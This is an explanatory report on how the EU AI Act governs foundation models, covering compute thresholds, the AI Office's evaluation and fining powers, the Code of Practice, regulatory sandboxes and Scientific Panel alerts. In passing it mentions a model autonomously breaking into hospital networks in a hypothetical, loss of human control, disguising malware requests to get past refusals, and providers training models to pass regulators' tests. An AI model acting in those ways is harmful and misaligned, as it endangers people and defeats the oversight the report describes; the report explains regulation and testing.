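# Regulatory sandboxes and scientific advisory panels in the governance of AI foundation models

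## Foundation models, the AI Act and the two tools

Governments can use scientific advisory panels and regulatory sandboxes to gain technical knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI). A scientific advisory panel is a group of independent experts who advise a regulator and can warn it of dangers. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, provides for both.

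Governments feel the lack of knowledge most with foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete but serves as the common base for many products. Training usually relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns from a task derived from the data itself, such as predicting a missing word. Nobody needs to label the examples, so the dataset can be very large. Developers then adapt the model through further training, called fine-tuning, or through written instructions.

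This way of building AI has two consequences for regulators. A flaw in the foundation model passes to every product built on it, and the model can develop abilities in training that nobody designed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 could take up a new task from a short description in its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody had specifically trained for this ability or anticipated it.

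### Models and systems

The AI Act's legal term for a foundation model is general-purpose AI model, or GPAI model. The Act defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications (*Article 3*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act's definitions as amended in 2026).

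An AI system is a product or service built on one or more models, and the Act regulates it separately from them. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) in the text that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. If a software firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on a model from the French company Mistral, the firm is the provider of the system because it places the tool on the market under its own name, while Mistral remains the provider of the model.

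Different rules apply to the two companies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and GPAI models by their capabilities. The job-application tool is "high-risk" because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists recruitment software in that class, along with exam scoring and credit scoring. Mistral's model has no single use by which to classify it. A legal commentary on Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful model to a jet engine that could go into many craft, civilian or military.

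Supervision is divided along the same line, with some overlap. The Commission alone supervises GPAI models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the Commission also supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission therefore supervises ChatGPT, and a national authority supervises the job-application tool.

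### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

All GPAI providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Examples in the recitals include help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control.

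Capabilities are hard to measure, so legislators used training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication, used to train a model. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is a GPAI model, provided that it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model can exceed this lower threshold and still not be general-purpose, for example if it used 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech.

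For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it processes). The factor 6 arises because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

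C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

The model exceeds the threshold by a fifth. A provider can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. By the Commission's figures for one common chip (989 trillion operations per second, at 50% utilisation), 10,000 chips would need about 28 days for this training run.

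The European Commission tolerates an error of 30% either way, so the true figure in the example could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, above or below the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens instead of 10, the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold, so the presumption would not apply. But the total must include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, and about 4% more compute would put the model over. The total excludes testing and, if the model is distilled from a larger "parent" model, the training of the parent.

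A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts, since companies plan and reserve computing power in advance. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. Citing safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody has to manage. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on grounds such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can reach. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and whether 10^25 is still the right number is disputed.

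### Why legislators doubt that ordinary rules can keep up

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it, and the AI Act's history is an example. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with rules that sorted AI by risk and no chapter on GPAI models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament and the Council then added a GPAI chapter during negotiations. The Commission could not enforce that chapter until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

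Technical standards have been slower still. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. The delay may reflect the habits of standards committees as much as the speed of AI, but either way it leaves companies waiting to learn what compliance requires.

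Speed is only part of the difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described a deeper problem: to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are while they can still change the technology, and they rarely do. The effects are hard to predict until the technology is widely used, and by then industries and habits have grown up around it. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov, writing in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge's summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Quicker legislation would not remove this dilemma, because legislators who act early do not yet know what the effects will be. Collingridge advised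 favouring decisions that people can still correct once they discover a mistake.

The recitals adopted by the Council of the European Union cover both halves of the dilemma. According to one, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release, or once other companies start to work with it. Regulators cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and according to another recital, compliance measures may be harder to carry out after a developer has released a model as open source.

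In the meantime, a new model's developer holds most of what is known about it. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish research on foundation models, much of which is public, from their deployment, which companies govern through proprietary practices, often using private data. Applying the compute threshold, for example, depends on the provider, which chooses the method, estimates the figure and reports the result. Companies' own knowledge is incomplete, because emergent abilities can surprise them too. But they have the model, the training records and the computing power to find out more, while outsiders have these only if the company or the law provides them.

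### The bodies and documents of the AI Act

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models. It has had enforcement powers over their providers since 2 August 2026, including the power to demand documents and test models.

Three other bodies give advice. The Scientific Panel consists of up to 60 independent experts, who help the AI Office monitor GPAI models and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model they consider dangerous. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and coordinates how they apply the Act. The Advisory Forum consists of stakeholders from industry, start-ups, academia and civil society, who represent interests, which members of the Scientific Panel are not supposed to do.

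The Code of Practice is a voluntary text that GPAI providers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties. It appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board confirmed it as adequate on 1 August, according to *AI Act*, a running timeline by the law firm Arendt. The 2026 amendment, commonly called the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems and allowed the Office to open its own regulatory sandbox. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the change.

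### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Regulatory sandboxes began in 2016 in the United Kingdom's regulation of financial technology, according to Marcelin's European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Governments later tried them in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. Under the AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a controlled framework in which a competent authority lets a company develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time. They first agree on a sandbox plan that sets the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The company hopes to learn how the law applies to its product before selling it, while the authority hopes to learn about the technology. The Act's recitals list this "regulatory learning" among the aims.

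Software engineers also use the word "sandbox" for an isolated test environment, where they can run a program or a model without letting it affect anything outside. An engineer might, for example, run a new model on a machine with no internet connection. This is a technical barrier and involves no regulator. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, and the system being tested need not be isolated. A hospital supplier is in a regulatory sandbox if it tries a diagnostic system on consenting patients under a plan agreed with the national authority. A test can use both kinds of sandbox, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

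The Act's legal definition of a regulatory sandbox covers providers of AI systems but does not mention GPAI models, which are the subject of the Scientific Panel's alerts.

### Dates and positions

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives most of the dates below as they stand after the Omnibus. The deadline for older models comes from the Commission's guidelines, and the Omnibus's starting date comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

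| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers begin; the AI Board, Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum are due |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the GPAI rules begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material apply |
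| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox in operation; GPAI models on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The sandbox deadline was originally 2 August 2026, so member states have gained a year.

Views differ on where a regulator should get its technical knowledge. The argument for the AI Office is that a regulator needs its own staff to inspect and test models, and legal powers to make companies cooperate. Supporters of the Scientific Panel would rather draw on outside scientists, who can raise an alarm without waiting for officials to notice a problem. The argument for regulatory sandboxes is that authorities learn by supervising a product as it is developed, before release. Others look beyond the Act's own bodies to government testing institutes, private auditors and international expert panels. A government can combine several of these approaches, as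 the EU does, but experts and money are scarce, and it can decide not to fund one tool because another looks sufficient on paper.

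## The case for the AI Office: a regulator with power to inspect and test models

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can test a provider's model, restrict its sale in the EU, fine the provider and order it to hand over documents. A company may ignore an outside scientist's questions or stay out of a regulatory sandbox, but it cannot opt out of the Office's oversight. Supporters of a central regulator argue that these powers bring out information a company would rather keep to itself.

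The most prominent supporter is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. In July 2026, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she called the Act the "world's strongest framework" against the potential risks of advanced AI. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, she sees a danger that companies will release products they have not tested enough because their rivals are so close behind. She also pointed to several incidents in which developers could not control their own services. She told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU counts such loss of control among the most serious security risks, according to Cakirtekin's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). If competition rewards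 companies for testing less, a rule that binds them all removes some of the disadvantage of testing carefully.

There is also a case for one authority instead of 27 national ones. Virkkunen counts about ten companies with the most advanced models, including American and Chinese companies. If every member state built its own team to test those models, the teams would compete for the same few specialists and might reach different conclusions about the same model. The European Parliament and Council gave coherence and effectiveness as reasons when they widened the Office's powers in 2026.

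Virkkunen does not think newer kinds of AI require a new law. In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), she argued that the Act already covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, because its provisions are technology-neutral. The Office still has to work out how to test these agents.

### From notification to the provider's own tests

Suppose an American company plans a model that will exceed the compute threshold. The Act applies even if the company has no office in Europe, because the rules cover anyone who places a model on the EU market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

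The company's notification to the Commission must include the information that shows the model will cross the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. If the company doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model anyway, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. The company would then also risk a fine for failing to notify. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

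Under the Act, a company that has notified the Office does not need its permission to release the model, but Article 55 makes the company responsible for assessing it. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the company must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, for example by disguising a request for malware as a school exercise. The company must document these tests, and it must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development and release. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

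"State of the art" obliges the provider to keep up as testing methods improve, but the phrase is vague. The Act does not list the tests or state what result would be too dangerous, so companies and the Office need a more detailed text to work from.

### The Code's safety and security chapter

The Code of Practice provides that detail, in a chapter that covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs it first writes a safety and security framework, a standing document explaining how it will judge and limit the risks of its models. The 2025 text names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's list of large-scale harms, as given in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, contains the same four and adds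 threats to fundamental rights.

For each risk, the company defines tiers, measurable levels of danger normally expressed as capabilities. For example, a lower tier might be a model that helps a trained biologist work faster, and a higher tier one that guides a beginner through making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities, so that the company decides how to handle a more dangerous model before it has one. The company then tests the model, assigns it to a tier, allows a margin for error and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

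The company sets out this reasoning in a model report, which it sends to the AI Office around the time of release. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the risk acceptable. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

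OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Commission stated around the start of enforcement that most of the relevant providers had signed. (A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, but it concerns different duties.)

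A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the law. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A company that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it obeys the law unless they can show otherwise. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus's recitals that signing the Code does not give a company this presumption. The Office may still investigate a signatory.

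### Documents first, then the model

Four articles of the amended Act set out the Commission's main powers over model providers: Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines. Until August 2026, companies could refuse the Office's requests for information or access. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen had pointed out beforehand that complying with both kinds of request would become mandatory.

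The European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice for checking compliance. The Office has held these dialogues since 2025, expects to hold more, and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

A request for information is the mildest of those powers. Article 91 lets the Commission ask providers for the documents the Act obliges them to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. Each question must serve an assessment of compliance or, if the Scientific Panel has asked for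 the information, the Panel's tasks, so the Commission cannot use Article 91 simply to learn about the industry.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, on two grounds. The first is to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. Suppose the American company reports that its model is no help to bioterrorists, but its only documented test is a short multiple-choice one. The Office could then run a harder test. The second ground is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. In this case the Act does not require the Office to exhaust its requests for documents first, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use.

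How much an evaluation reveals depends on the tester's access to the model. Most outsiders can reach a commercial model only through an API, which lets other software send it requests and receive answers. API testing shows how the model behaves with its filters and refusals in place. This is useful, but it does not show what the model could do if someone stole it and removed those safeguards. To find that out, testers need the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so they can retrain it to stop refusing.

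Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. Under these rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission can request:

- the model's weights and source code
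- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running
- every level of access that the company's own employees have, and possibly more

The access the Commission demands must suit the aims of the evaluation, so it could not demand a model's weights to check a copyright policy. It can set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot technically comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. It can also make the provider stop logging the Commission's activity where the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspects.

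The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, or recruit others through an open call or a procedure under the EU's financial rules. It judges independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and have security arrangements for confidential material. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission ends the appointment in response to such an objection only if the provider clearly proves that the expert fails the criteria.

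These powers are strong on paper. An evaluator with the weights and the same access as an employee could in principle learn as much about the model as the company knows, and sometimes more.

### Corrective measures and fines

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider mitigate it. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that fails to comply faces a fine. The provider may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter.

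Article 93 is unevenly drafted. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the duties of ordinary GPAI providers, but this clause omits Article 55, which sets out the duties for the most dangerous models. For those models, the Commission must complete an evaluation before it can request mitigation. Oddly, the clause on restriction and withdrawal doesn't require an evaluation, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission presumably could not justify pulling a model from the market without solid evidence, so in most cases it will evaluate the model first anyway. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without having evaluated the model.

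Evaluations take time, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can keep a model off the market on the basis of a prima facie finding of an infringement. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant.

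The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement and take into account any commitments the company has made under the Code. It can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, such as withholding information, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model.

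Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide, explains that the maximum fine of 7% or €35 million is for practices the Act bans outright, and that fines for model providers follow a separate rule. The 7% maximum given in some press reports is therefore wrong for model providers.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the evidence, although some confidential documents go only to its outside lawyers and experts. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings suspend it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions,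 but they also mean that a contested fine will probably come long after newer models have replaced the one at issue.

### What the AI Omnibus added

Many harms depend on the filters, tools and instructions that a company adds to its model, so an office that supervised only models would miss part of the problem. Article 75(1), which the Omnibus rewrote, therefore puts both systems such as ChatGPT and their underlying models under the Office's exclusive supervision.

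Grok, the chatbot available on the social network X, is an example. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X. The new Article 75(1) also lets the AI Office apply the AI Act to systems in such platforms, although the European Parliament and Council want the Office to start from the risk assessments and audits that platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act.

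National authorities still supervise AI systems in several sensitive areas, even when the same company makes both the model and the system. These areas include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide. If a national authority suspects an infringement by a system under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will.

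The Omnibus also gave the AI Office tools for supervising systems that it does not have for models:

| Power | Over GPAI models | Over AI systems under Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Binding request | Simple request, which a company may decline but may not answer falsely, or binding decision |
| Access | Model, weights, source code and hosting | Access to the system and explanations of it |
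| Inspections | None in Articles 91–93 | Remote or on-site, on premises in the EU |
| Commitments | Binding if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers them | Binding if the company offers them |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other infringements |
| Daily penalties | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

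During an inspection, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can order a company to preserve data and can recover the full cost of its supervision from one that has broken the rules.

The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's European offices over ChatGPT, but the Act gives it no equivalent power over the model that ChatGPT runs on. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the Omnibus allows the Office to use what it finds for the purposes of the whole Act. Documents from an inspection of ChatGPT could presumably support a case about the model. A greater obstacle is that the Office can carry out on-site inspections only in the EU, while a company may keep its researchers and training records in California. The Office would then have to rely on remote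 inspections and requests for information.

### The objection that companies assess themselves

Despite the AI Office's powers, a company still produces most of the evidence about its own model. It chooses the tests, defines the risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it signed the Code, it also selects the outside evaluators. A company with billions invested in a model has reasons to choose tests that the model will pass. Without lying, it can also stop looking for problems early or treat an ambiguous result as reassuring.

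Article 55 makes the provider responsible for the evaluation that Virkkunen described in July, when she said that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market and called testing before release key to reducing risk. The Act is stricter with some AI systems. If a high-risk system supervised by the Office needs a third-party assessment, the Omnibus makes the Office responsible for having it tested before sale by accredited bodies, which the company pays. The Act has no such requirement for foundation models, however capable they are.

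Defenders of the scheme can answer that regulators in other fields also depend on companies' own tests. Drug makers run and pay for trials of their medicines because nobody else has the product, the data and the money. The comparison supports the division of labour, but a medicines regulator examines the results before sale and can refuse approval, a step this scheme lacks.

A better reply is that the Office can check what a company tells it. It can fine a company up to 3% of turnover for misleading answers, and it can repeat a doubtful test with access to the weights. It also hears from people the company does not control, including the Scientific Panel, which can send it a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), firms that build products on a model can complain about its provider. A bank that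 builds a service on a model, for example, may notice a failure that the developer missed or did not report. Mondaq's legal commentary notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

The Office has also begun to influence how models are tested. According to TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that models are now so advanced that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time. For that reason, the Commission included guidance on external evaluation with its first requests for information. The guidance is not binding, but it narrows a company's freedom to choose a lenient evaluator.

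How well this answers the objection depends on when the danger is discovered. Once a model is on the market, customers, researchers and rivals can try it and bring evidence to the Office. Before release, hardly anyone has used it except the company and the evaluators it selected. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models already on the market, so the Office could test one before release, but the company does not have to delay the launch during the test. To stop the launch, the Commission would have to restrict the model or order interim measures while the company still holds most of the evidence the Commission needs.

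## The case for the Scientific Panel: outside experts who can raise an alert

The Scientific Panel can advise the AI Office, ask it to obtain documents from a provider, and send it a qualified alert. The panel cannot fine a company or demand access to its model. The argument for the panel is that its members have knowledge the Office would struggle to recruit, and that they can warn of a danger when officials would rather not.

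*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) argued that the panel needs people outside the leading companies who have uncovered the capabilities and risks of foundation models. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, considered the results of earlier EU expert groups mixed. Their members were generalists who were often involved in policy discussions but had little contact with the newest technology. Zenner credited much of the Code of Practice's adoption to vice-chairs who had hands-on experience and put in many hours.

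Few people have this experience, and many of them would probably not give up their research for a government post. Those who did would gradually lose touch with the work that made them useful. Panel members keep their jobs, mostly at universities, and give the Office some of their time. They also cover more subjects than a small staff can. The European Commission lists capability evaluation, cyber offence, providers' own cybersecurity and measuring compute among the panel's fields. The Office may need a specialist in measuring compute for two weeks and then not again for a year. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before enforcement began, so 60 outside experts are a large addition, even part-time.

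Officials may be reluctant to raise an alert because they deal with the same ten or so companies year after year and depend on their cooperation in technical dialogues. An official who accepted a company's model report may hesitate to call it wrong later. Senior officials may also want to avoid a dispute with a foreign government over one of its most valuable companies. This does not prove that the AI Office has ignored a danger, but it is a reason to let outside experts raise an alert. Under the Act, panel members "shall neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 68*).

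### A qualified alert on an imagined model

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, a fifth below the compute threshold, and sells access to it through an API. Because the model is below the threshold, the law does not presume that it has systemic risk. A panel member who studies cybersecurity then finds that the model, given ordinary software tools, can break into hospital networks without human help by exploiting software used by hospitals in many member states.

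The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which established the panel and its procedures, lets members prepare an alert at any time without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level
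- the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk

The imagined model could qualify for an alert on both grounds. The break-ins are a specific danger that affects several countries, unlike a general worry that AI might one day harm hospitals. The model could also meet the conditions for systemic risk despite its modest training compute. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes that an alert can lead the Commission to designate such a model. Alerts can catch some dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, such as those made capable with less compute by better training methods.

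"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits experts who usually cannot see inside the model. The alert must still include a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. In this case it would probably attach the member's test results and a list of the affected software.

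The panel can issue the alert only if a majority of all its members agree, and a majority of those who happen to vote is not enough. With 60 members, the minimum is:

60 ÷ 2 + 1 = 31

If 45 members voted, 30 for and 15 against, the alert would fail despite two-to-one support. Members who do not reply because they are travelling or busy therefore have the same effect as opponents. In the regulation's recitals, the European Commission justifies the requirement by the consequences an alert can have for a provider. The panel's rules of procedure must provide for voting by "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. This could reduce the effect of absences, but the implementing regulation does not settle whether the panel may use the procedure for alerts.

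After the vote, the panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. Security matters because an alert could help criminals, for example by describing how a model breaks into hospital computer systems. The panel can also use the interface to correct, modify or withdraw an alert.

The AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It has two weeks from when the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. Suppose the alert arrives on 1 March. On 12 March the Office asks how the member tested the model, and the panel answers on 26 March. The Office then has until 9 April, more than five weeks after the alert arrived. The regulation does not limit how many times the Office can ask.

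If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The panel's Secretariat, in consultation with the Chair, appoints a rapporteur (the panel member who leads a task) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

An alert about a concrete risk can concern any GPAI model, but Article 92 allows the Office to investigate systemic risks only in models already classed as having systemic risk. The Commission could first designate the imagined model as having systemic risk, or the Office could check whether the provider was complying with its ordinary duties, starting with the provider's documents. Either course takes time, and the model would remain on sale meanwhile unless the Commission found grounds for interim measures.

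### A request for the provider's documents

The panel may want to know more before it votes. For instance, the provider may have tested the model's hacking abilities and kept the results to itself. *Recital 163* states that the panel needs a way to get such information for its tasks. The panel cannot demand it from the provider, so it asks the AI Office, and the European Commission decides whether to send the provider a request.

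Members can begin work on an alert by themselves, but only a rapporteur can make the request, and the Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's Chair. This gives the Commission some control from the start. The implementing regulation does not specify what members should do if the Commission appoints nobody.

At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must authorise the rapporteur to proceed. The threshold is lower than for an alert, presumably because a request for documents accuses nobody. The rapporteur then has to show that:

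- a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task
- the amount, scope, detail and type of information do not exceed what the task requires

A request for all the provider's training records would almost certainly fail the second condition, while one for the results of the provider's hacking tests on a single version of the model would have a better chance of meeting it.

The AI Office assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It again has two weeks from receipt of a complete request, and it can delay the start by asking for more information. If it finds the request justified, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, so approval is not automatic. The two weeks exclude the time the provider gets to answer.

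The documents go only to the rapporteur and the contributors, for a limited period that the Office can extend. The rapporteur must first describe how the documents will be kept confidential and promise to use them only for the stated purpose. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

These restrictions protect companies, but they make an informed vote on an alert harder. If the Commission appoints the usual rapporteur and two contributors, only those three members can read the provider's test results. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 must come from members who have not seen the results and have to trust their colleagues' judgement. In an urgent case, the panel would probably do better to issue an alert on the evidence it already has, because the standard is only reason to suspect and the AI Office can obtain the documents itself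 afterwards.

### Hearings, national authorities and evaluations

Most of the panel's work will probably be more routine than raising alerts. Under Article 68, it helps develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. Members can also start these tasks themselves, but the Commission pays only for work that the AI Office has requested.

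The panel can hold public-interest hearings with companies, researchers and civil society to gather evidence. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the Chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had proposed requiring the panel to consult such groups when preparing alerts and opinions, but the Commission made hearings optional. Compulsory consultation would bring in more evidence, but it could delay an urgent alert and warn the provider that one was coming.

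National authorities can also ask the panel for help. The European Commission's *Recital 151* lists strengthening national capacities as a reason for this support. Suppose a national authority suspects that a tool for sorting job applications rejects older candidates because of a fault in the underlying foundation model. The authority may have nobody who can trace the problem. It can request the panel's help through the AI Office, explaining why it needs the help and why the request is proportionate. The Office has two weeks from a complete request to decide, and it considers how much time the experts have and whether all member states are getting fair access to them. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The Office must give the authority reasons for any refusal.

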